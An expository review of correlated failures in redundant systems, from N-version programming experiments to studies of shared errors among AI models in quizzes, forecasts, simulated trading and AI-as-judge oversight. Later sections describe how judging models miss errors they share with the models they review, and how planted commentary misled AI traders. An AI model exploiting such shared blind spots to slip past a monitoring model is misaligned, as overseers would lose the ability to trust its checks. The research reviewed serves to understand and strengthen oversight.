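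Averaging an ensemble's estimates reduces error less when their errors are correlated, just as diversifying a portfolio reduces risk less when its assets are correlated. In the hiring simulations, the error in each estimate of a candidate's true value has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging ten estimates reduces this to 0.16 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.37 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

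*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that a single developer can sometimes produce the necessary diversity from one set of data, depending on why the models make mistakes. Training a model often involves random choices, and if these cause a mistake, retraining with different ones may produce a model that avoids it. But if the data lack relevant examples, all the models trained on them may make the same mistake.

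Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to a group whose qualifications look unusual. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants will contain nobody from this group about 37 per cent of the time. Every model trained on a sample without the group may reject its qualified members, however many models the developer trains. To reduce the chance of missing the group to 1 per cent, the developer needs a sample of about 4,600.

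An ensemble can therefore replace many separate algorithms if someone keeps funding different data and methods and checks that the members don't all fail on the same cases. Neither averaging nor shared use ensures that this happens. Even then, a fault in the program that combines the estimates would affect every user, as a fault in the last device of von Neumann's machine would affect its output.

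### Acting alone

When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, the step will be taken more often than is best if each actor relies on its own judgement, even if all of them want only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed this in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and called it the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose several governments could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and that doing so would cause more harm than good. If each government independently has a 5 per cent chance of concluding the opposite, the chance that at least one sprays is 5 per cent with one government, 23 per cent with five and 40 per cent with ten. Although none of them is reckless, the governments form a series system, in which one failure is enough to cause the harm. To bring the risk with ten governments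 back to 5 per cent, each would have to be about ten times less likely to make the mistake.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because the other bidders all thought the item was worth less. In the same way, the government most likely to spray is the one that has most overestimated the benefits.

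Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They could discuss their evidence before deciding, agree to follow a group decision or defer to the others' views. If five governments whose errors are independent follow a majority vote, the chance that they approve the harmful spraying falls to about 0.12 per cent.

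A government can also learn from others' decisions not to act, even without seeing their studies. Suppose spraying is initially as likely to be beneficial as harmful, and each government has a 5 per cent chance of error whichever is true. One government finds in its own study that spraying is beneficial, but knows that four others have studied the question independently and decided against it. The odds are then 6,859 to 1 that spraying is harmful.

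Restraint sacrifices more of the potential benefit when governments exchange no information. If ten governments each acted on only about a tenth of their favourable judgements, chosen at random, the chance of harmful spraying would fall to 5 per cent. But if spraying were beneficial, it would happen only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if one government made the decision.

Giving every government a veto creates the opposite error. If spraying is beneficial and each of ten governments has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will block it 40 per cent of the time. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. Many people now admired for their discoveries or reforms acted against the views of most of their contemporaries.

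That record is a better guide to acts that people can reverse, such as prescribing a new medicine, than to risks that could end civilisation. Requiring wide agreement makes more sense before taking such a risk. But a veto can also cause irreversible harm if it blocks an urgent response to a pandemic or an approaching asteroid.

### Who has to approve

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed the general choice between these two errors in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In what they call a *polyarchy*, a project goes ahead if any one of several decision-makers approves it. In a *hierarchy*, it needs approval at every level. A market resembles a polyarchy because an inventor whom one investor turns down can approach another. A bureaucracy that requires several signatures resembles a hierarchy.

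If each of two reviewers independently approves a project with probability p, a polyarchy accepts it with probability 2p − p² and a hierarchy with probability p². The polyarchy is therefore more likely to accept any project, good or bad, by

2p(1 − p)

Suppose each reviewer approves 90 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of bad ones. The polyarchy then accepts 99 per cent of the good projects and 19 per cent of the bad, while the hierarchy accepts 81 per cent of the good and 1 per cent of the bad. Because the polyarchy accepts 18 percentage points more of both kinds, it does better than the hierarchy if the good projects would together bring more benefit than the bad ones would do harm, and worse if the harm would be greater.

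Now suppose that half of all proposals are good, and that each bad project does a hundred times as much harm as a good one does good. For every hundred proposals, a single reviewer would leave society worse off by the value of 455 good projects. Requiring two approvals reduces the loss to 9.5, and requiring three produces a gain of about 31. A fourth reviewer increases the gain slightly, but a fifth blocks so many good projects that the gain shrinks. Larger possible harms therefore justify requiring more approvals, up to a point.

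It is hard to tell from a group's size which error it will tend to make. Ten officials who must all sign a document will reject too much, while ten investors who can each act alone will accept too much. But this difference disappears if all the members share the same mistaken belief, because each group then makes the same decisions as a single person would.

### Racing

All these models of approval treat an actor's chance of error as fixed, but competition can raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this effect with several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

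Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

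Suppose first that no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. Giving up a small amount of safety increases a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each victory taken from a rival is worth an extra se on average. The sacrifice costs the team something only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The costs and benefits balance when every team chooses

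s = μ/(ne)

or complete safety if this formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − s.

| Number of teams, at maximum enmity | Risk of disaster if μ = 1 | Risk of disaster if μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 50% | 0% |
| Five | 80% | 20% |
| Ten | 90% | 60% |

When μ is 1, a team can make up for the largest possible difference in skill by abandoning safety, so teams are strongly tempted to cut corners. When μ is 4, skill matters much more and the risk is lower. In this version of the model, halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. With μ at 4, for example, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent both for ten teams with an enmity of 0.5 and for five teams at maximum enmity.

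The race is more dangerous when teams know something about skill than when they know nothing. With five teams, maximum enmity and a μ of 4, the risk is 20 per cent if no team knows any skill levels, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 45 per cent if every team knows them all. In the last case, a team with a narrow lead has to cut its safety until the runner-up would no longer gain by taking an even greater risk to overtake it.

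Adding teams sometimes reduces the risk. When each team knows only its own skill, the more skilled teams can be more careful and still have a good chance of winning, and a larger field is likely to have a more skilled winner. With a μ of 1 and an enmity of 0.1, adding a third team reduces the risk from 39.4 to 37.5 per cent, but adding a fourth raises it to 38.5 per cent.

In the first row of the table, a team without rivals chooses complete safety and faces no risk. This result depends on the model's most important assumption for the choice between one actor and many, which is that the team knows how to make its AI safe and will not fool itself about the danger. If even the most careful team had a one in five chance of causing a disaster, a single team would carry a 20 per cent risk, compared with 36 per cent for five teams at maximum enmity with a μ of 4, knowing nobody's skill. The model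 also ends when the first team succeeds, so rivals cannot correct the winner's mistakes or limit its power.

In later models, the harm from racing depends more on circumstances. Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, studied developers who copy whichever strategies have been most successful. Developers who ignore safety move faster but may suffer setbacks. If dominance is achievable soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. But private and public interests conflict only at some levels of risk. When setbacks are likely enough, developers have their own reasons to be careful, and when setbacks are rare, society may benefit from speed. In a long race, encouraging risk-taking can sometimes improve the overall result, so safety rules that help in one race can do harm in another.

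In the model in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2022), developers are more likely to follow shared safety rules when the group is small, complying is a small burden, and they believe that failure is a serious risk. A few developers who can reach an agreement might therefore show some of the restraint of a single project, without any one of them controlling the rest.

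## Experiments with separately written software

Comparing separately written programs is a direct way to measure how correlated real failures are. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so a backup running identical software fails on the same input, as the second guidance computer on Ariane 5 did.

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming* in 1978 to get round this. Several teams separately write the same program from one specification, a document that sets out what the program must do. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer, as in von Neumann's voting machines. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand (p = 0.001). If they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same input with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three times in a million.

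By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs to control the flaps of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg. The signals turned red if the two programs disagreed. Some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than a program working alone would need to be, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. These systems and proposals all depended on the versions rarely failing on the same inputs.

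### Twenty-seven programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of a small missile-defence program. The program takes up to a hundred radar points, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

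Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference. Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the average program failed 702 of the million cases.

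Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more programs would fail on the same case if their failures were independent. The calculation gives about 126 of the million cases, but the real number was 1,255. Three or more programs should have failed together less than once, but they did so 704 times. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and a program from California failed on all of the same cases.

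Four of the students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Experience did little to prevent shared faults, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several in common with others.

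Voting still helped a great deal. Across all possible groups of three programs, the majority failed in an average of about 37 cases in a million, roughly a nineteenth as often as the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, so an engineer using the simple formula that assumes independence would have thought the system more than thirty times safer than it was.

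### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment's program was too small, that 200 tests were too few and that a class of students had not followed the proper method. Avizienis (1990) describes that method in *Software Fault Tolerance*. It includes explicit requirements for diversity and rules on isolation and communication between teams. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), teams wrote six versions of a program in six programming languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

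Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that the UCLA group should have counted coincident failures instead of shared faults, because a vote compares outputs and two programs can fail on the same input through quite different faults. Many of the faults behind the coincident failures in their own experiment had looked unrelated and lay in different parts of the code. They found no test of independence in the UCLA papers. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and fixed the algorithms in such detail that the versions had little room to differ. A study of eight versions by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures, perhaps because people who design tests overlook the same unusual cases as people who write programs.

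The best evidence against the critics came from NASA's follow-up, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used 20 programs from four universities and a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was in the research group. According to Knight and Leveson, it also found that the programs did not fail independently. They are a party to the dispute, but the failure rates they report from the NASA study fit their own results. The average program failed on 0.6 per cent of inputs, while the average voting group of three failed on 0.02 per cent.

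Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics supposed. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently for one program, and said explicitly that this did not make N-version programming useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reached a similar view in their review of the research, *Modelling software design diversity*. They found clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain over a single one, but no agreement about how much. The size of the gain is especially hard to determine for the most dangerous systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme levels of reliability such systems need.

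### Why some inputs defeat several programmers

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programs would fail together even if their authors worked in complete isolation. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ², so over all inputs the chance that both fail is

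(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the chance of joint failure if the programs failed independently. The second measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a program fail. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the next program is more likely to fail too.

Suppose a program fails on one input in a thousand on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two separately written programs fail together on one input in a million. If instead a tenth of programs fail on one input in a hundred and none fail on the rest, the average failure rate is the same, but two programs fail together a hundred times as often. A majority vote among three programs then fails on 0.028 per cent of inputs, which is better than the 0.1 per cent for a single program but far worse than the 0.0003 per cent expected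 if failures were independent.

Voting can also make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of programmers would write software that fails on a given input, a majority vote among three versions fails on it about 65 per cent of the time. Adding more versions raises that figure, because the majority in a larger group is more likely to match the majority of all programmers.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions written by different methods and showed that this lowers the chance that several fail together, because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. For two versions written by two methods, the covariance between the methods' difficulties replaces the variance in the formula, and a covariance can be negative. If one method's programs can fail only on one input in a hundred, and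 the other's only on a different one in a hundred, the two never fail together, which is better than independence. Separating the teams doesn't achieve this if they have all learned to approach the problem in the same way.

### AI agents repeat the experiment

Writing a program several times costs several times as much, so developers largely reserved the method for safety-critical systems. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with them.

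In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which write and correct programs with little human help. The researchers made 69 attempts using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. In 48 of these attempts, the agents produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran these programs on a million random cases.

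| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs accepted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases where two or more failed, if independent | 126 | 115 |
| Cases where two or more failed, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million, single program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, vote of three, if independent | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Average failures per million, vote of three, observed | 37 | 131 |

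Cases on which two or more AI-written programs failed were less than four times as common as independence predicts, compared with ten times in 1986. This count doesn't distinguish a case on which two programs fail from one on which twenty do, so the lower ratio doesn't show that the AI agents produced more diverse programs. The totals that Ron and colleagues report imply that 18 of the 48 AI-written programs failed on the same 419 cases, whereas in 1986 no more than eight programs failed on any one case. As a result, although the average AI-written program was more reliable than the average student's, the average voting group was less reliable. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different random cases and reference programs.

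Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the first circle can be far bigger than the second. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems contained this mistake, but none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any case.

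Ron and colleagues stress that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed, but this figure overstates the benefit of voting. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed on their own, and any two of them outvote a faulty third, so 10,296 groups were certain never to fail. In each of the other 7,000 groups, at least two programs had faults, and voting removed every failure in 1,548 of these groups, or 22 per cent.

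Much of the fall in average failures from 387 to 131 is also due to one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been 173, and voting would have reduced this only to about 123. Protection against such a program is still valuable, because someone who picked a single program at random might have got that one, whereas no group of three failed more than 419 times.

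### Mixing models

We cannot tell from one missile-defence program how general these results are. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and had the rest vote in groups of three or five.

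They then divided the improvement from voting by the improvement expected if the versions failed independently. If voting raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 per cent, and independence would have raised it to 95, the score would be 3/7, or about 0.43. The actual scores were 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. When all the members came from one model, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing programming languages helped less than mixing models, and mixing prompts hardly helped.

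No mixed group did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had a reliability of 0.98 alone, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. This resembles Markowitz's exception to diversifying, but it helps only someone who already knows which model is best at the task.

Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models. In their study, the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, so newer models might fail more independently. But the researchers expect independence to be harder to achieve in real software, where requirements are vague and keep changing, than in contest problems, which are short and precisely worded. They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways,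 mostly because they relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged.

Whether a partial gain is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. If we apply a similar measure to the individual cases in the 1986 experiment, voting achieved about 95 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. But the groups failed more than thirty times as often as they would have if failures had been independent. The improvement matters more for software whose users can tolerate an occasional error, while the excess failures are the greater concern for a system that must almost never fail, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown.

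### The shared specification

In both missile-defence experiments, every version started from the same document, and voting cannot correct a mistake in it. Ron and colleagues found that the specification did not say how to measure an angle in one place. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different answers under the specification's rounding rule, so some programs failed only because they followed the other reading. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification, which earlier researchers had already used, and thought that none of the common faults in their experiment came from it.

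A clear specification can still be wrong. If it required programs to ignore a certain kind of missile, every program that followed it correctly would do so, and the vote would be unanimous. Neither experiment could have detected such an error, because the reference program followed the same specification. The specification is therefore a single point of failure, however many teams work from it.

A longer, more exact specification reduces misreadings but leaves the teams less freedom to solve the problem in different ways, which was Knight and Leveson's complaint about the UCLA experiment. Another remedy is to write more than one specification. In one earlier project, researchers had two specifications written independently and checked them against each other before programming began, which exposed errors in time to correct them. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in their own experiment,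 each in a different specification language. But one person wrote all three, so a single misunderstanding of the task could have passed into every version.

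## Experiments on shared errors among AI models

A bank that distrusts one AI model's answer can ask a model from another company, but this adds protection only if the second model tends to be right where the first is wrong. In the programming contests, the failures of different models still overlapped. Models' errors overlap similarly in quizzes, forecasts and simulated trades, though researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the way companies build their models.

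### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on three sets of data. Two came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to the same multiple-choice questions. A leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, supplied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Stanford University's Helm leaderboard supplied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. For the third set, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the combinations by hand for comparison.

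Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, the average pair matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if each model chose at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, the average pair matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

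The researchers then estimated how much each shared feature adds to the agreement between models when the other features stay the same. For the résumés, they measured agreement by the correlation between the models' errors.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two average models with nothing listed below in common | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Added if the same company made both | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 (not significant) |
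| Added if both have the same architecture | 0.076 | no data | no data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.086 |

On Helm, high accuracy increases agreement between models about six times as much as sharing a company does. Someone who buys the best model from each of several companies is therefore likely to get models whose mistakes overlap more than usual. Company names can also be a poor guide to what two models have in common. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of Helm's questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

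In a simulated job market, using several models greatly reduced the share of applicants who got no interviews. Twenty employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If they had all used one model, 75 per cent of applicants would have had no interview. When each employer picked a model at random, the share was about 20 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for independent random rankings. Part of that gap may be harmless, because some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable. Employers hired best when they all used recent models, which agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did but were also more accurate.

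### How much agreement chance explains

The comparison with random choice assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option. But a question might have one tempting wrong option that models pick in three out of four errors. In that case, two models with nothing in common would give the same answer 59 per cent of the time when both were wrong, almost exactly the figure for Helm. A mistake in the answer key has a similar effect, because models that give the right answer all appear to make the same error. Accurate models rarely get easy questions wrong, so tempting options and faulty answer keys probably account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

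Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much these differences between questions matter. They reanalysed the data from both leaderboards, using the measure of Kim and colleagues and another from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They then applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Once the baseline allowed some questions and some wrong options to be harder than others, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

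This does not prove that the models err independently, as Jo and colleagues showed in a second experiment. They estimated question difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, which probably share designs and training data. The method classed every question these models all missed as hard, so their errors seemed unrelated. When Jo and colleagues added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. A test for monoculture can therefore miss it when nearly all the models sampled belong to it. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

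The later paper leaves the question open for Helm, which contains too few kinds of model to settle it. On Hugging Face, some of the structure remains. The models there fall into two groups that correspond to who made them and what they were built from, rather than to overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers, so the later one is partly a correction of his own earlier result.

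The objection does not change the counts of shared wrong answers, but it weakens one explanation for them, that models have converged because companies build them in similar ways. If three models all approve an unsafe bridge, the bridge is equally unsafe whether the calculation was hard or the models had learned the same bad rule. The remedy depends on the cause, however, because training a model on different data might correct a bad rule, whereas a question that misleads almost any reasoner will probably mislead the new model too. Eckhardt and Lee had made a similar point about programmers who work in complete isolation.

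The amount of overlap also varies with the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations and reports correlations between 0.38 and 0.65 when comparing which calculations each pair of models got right. The overlap was greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3 per cent of the legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly.

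### Forecasts of real events

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events, using questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some of the models' training data may have included the outcomes, but leaving out the 27 per cent of questions where this seemed likely raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.78.

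With a correlation of 0.77 between models' errors, the variance formula for portfolios implies that averaging three models removes only 15 per cent of the variance of a single model's error. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts would remove 53 per cent.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Spiro took the human figure from earlier research and did not measure it on the same questions. He also defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0, so all forecasters' errors include the same outcome. If half of the events happen, and two forecasters choose probabilities independently of the events and of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. This is because both forecasts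 are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it does not. People answering the Metaculus questions would share the outcomes too, so their correlation might be far above 0.3. Averaging still helps as little as the formula implies, but the cause could be common ignorance of the future instead of a common flaw in the models.

Human experts can also err together. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined forecasts of COVID-19 cases that research teams submitted to an American government project. The forecasting models fell into a few families. Errors within a family often had correlations above 0.95, while correlations between families were much weaker or even negative.

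Spiro's three models all overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a flaw. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, forecasters on Metaculus tended to misjudge the same topics as the models, which suggests that the models learned some of these biases from human writing. The comparison covers only five topics, but if it is right, a person who checks a model's forecast may share its biases even without having used AI.

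GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the newest models in Kim's hiring simulation all date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since. Studies of somewhat later models also find strong correlations, but more room for useful differences. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) used a forecasting tournament from 2025. xAI's Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but it was the hardest to replace in the best combination because its errors had little in common with the others'. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used a statistical method to set how much weight each of fifteen models received. Models with more independent errors received more weight, and a model's accuracy had almost no relation to its weight.

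Combining forecasts can make them less accurate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which twenty models ranked new ventures by their prospects. The combined ranking of all twenty was less accurate than the ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Pairing Gemini 2.5 Pro with another strong model improved accuracy slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance. Adding a weak forecaster helps only if its errors differ enough from the others' to make up for its lack of skill.

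### A market of AI traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, argue that better models can make a market less stable because they behave more alike. The researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. Each scenario combined a gap between an asset's price and its true value with a recent price trend, a level of volatility and analysts' views. For each scenario, the researchers asked each model five times how much to buy or sell, then averaged its answers.

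A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value and sells when it is above. For each model, Ross and colleagues estimated how much of its trading was explained by the gap between price and true value, and removed that part. They then correlated the remaining trading for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability had higher correlations.

The remaining part of a single model's trading had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of models could reduce this only to 0.010, about half. In the variance formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48 between models. Seven models would already reduce the variance to about 0.012, so adding more would make very little difference.

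These figures measure similar behaviour, which may not be error. Even with the effect of the gap removed, they include the models' responses to trends and analysts' views, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that some of those responses may be well reasoned. Weak models may also behave more erratically, which would lower their correlations. Correlation could therefore rise with capability partly because better models are more consistent.

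The researchers next simulated a market in a single asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were AI models and the rest bought and sold at random. As the share of AI traders grew, the price followed the true value more closely. With only AI traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Correlation makes the market more accurate when every trader makes the same correct judgement.

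In another version, all the AI traders read eight pieces of commentary in every round. All eight said the estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and recommended using a lower one. The average pricing error rose with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the error in a market with only random traders. After the true value jumped, the models sold when they should have bought. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time. With neutral commentary, all three models always traded in the right direction.

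The false commentary is a common-cause failure that the researchers built into the market. The experiment did not test a mixed market, because each simulation contained only one family of models. But the commentary misled all three families when they traded separately, so mixing them probably would not have helped much. Giving the traders different sources of information might have helped more. The researchers ran each condition only three times and did not test people, who might also have followed eight unanimous commentators.

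### Company or capability

Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agree more than two from different companies. Ross and colleagues found that sharing a company had no significant effect, and concluded that buying from more companies does not address the main cause of correlated failure.

Their experiment was too small to support that conclusion. An appendix lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. By comparison, the Hugging Face data contain more than 60,000 pairs. The 21 pairs are also not independent, because each model belongs to six of them, so the link with capability is less certain than its statistical significance suggests. Several of the models were small, cheap versions such as GPT-5 nano, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

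The two results may not conflict. Kim's estimate of the effect of sharing a company was nearly the same for the résumés as for Helm, but the résumé estimate, based on only 20 models, was not significant. A small effect would produce this pattern because it is hard to detect in a small sample.

The link between capability and shared errors has more support. On their study's project page, Goel and colleagues report that across more than 100 open-weight models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The objection about baselines applies here too, since a strong model's few errors fall mostly on questions that other strong models also get wrong. Either way, a buyer who adds a second strong model from another company will often find that it fails where the first one does.

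### Models that judge other models

Developers increasingly use one AI model to judge another's work, because people cannot read it all. Shared errors matter especially here, because the judge will approve a false answer if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues tested this by using a judge's own answers as the key for grading other models. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the judge had got the question wrong.

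*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested nine AI models as judges of free-form answers from 39 other models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, so removing a judge's own answers from a ranking does not make the ranking impartial.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced this bias by about 8 per cent, so hiding who wrote them would offer little protection. Judges also favoured answers from their own family of models. Those answers might really be better, though, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can confuse bias with quality.

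Some AI judges favour models from their own family, but others don't. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that two judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 per cent, while a third was 2.8 per cent harsher on its own. Using models from different families also doesn't guarantee different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family were more similar to those of a judge from Google's Gemma family than to those of a smaller Qwen model. A second check improved accuracy by 10 percentage points where the two judges' errors were least alike and by 3 points where they were most alike, though the experiment compared only six arrangements.

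*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows how much a group of similar judges can distort a vote. On one standard test, the majority of a panel was wrong in 319 cases. In 150 of them, removing one group of judges with similar errors would have made the majority right. Nobody could have known in advance which group to remove in each case, but the result shows that similar judges often outvoted the judges who had the right answer.

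Agreement among models does not show whether they share errors. According to *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), models may agree because they reason well independently, because they all saw the test questions in training, or because they inherited the same habits from related training. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a more direct check for software that compares how often a reviewing model misses flaws introduced by the model it reviews with how often it misses flaws planted by someone else. A higher miss rate for the reviewed model's flaws would mean that the two models share a blind spot.

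### Making models err differently

Repeating the training with different random choices is the easiest way to get another model, but it produces little diversity. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in these random choices had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge improved the panel only about a tenth as much as adding an independent judge would have.

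Developers can also deliberately train models to differ. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that pushes models to learn different internal features. It worked for image recognition, but no version of it did better than an ordinary group of language models trained with different random choices. The language models were trained on simple children's stories, so this result may not extend to larger ones.

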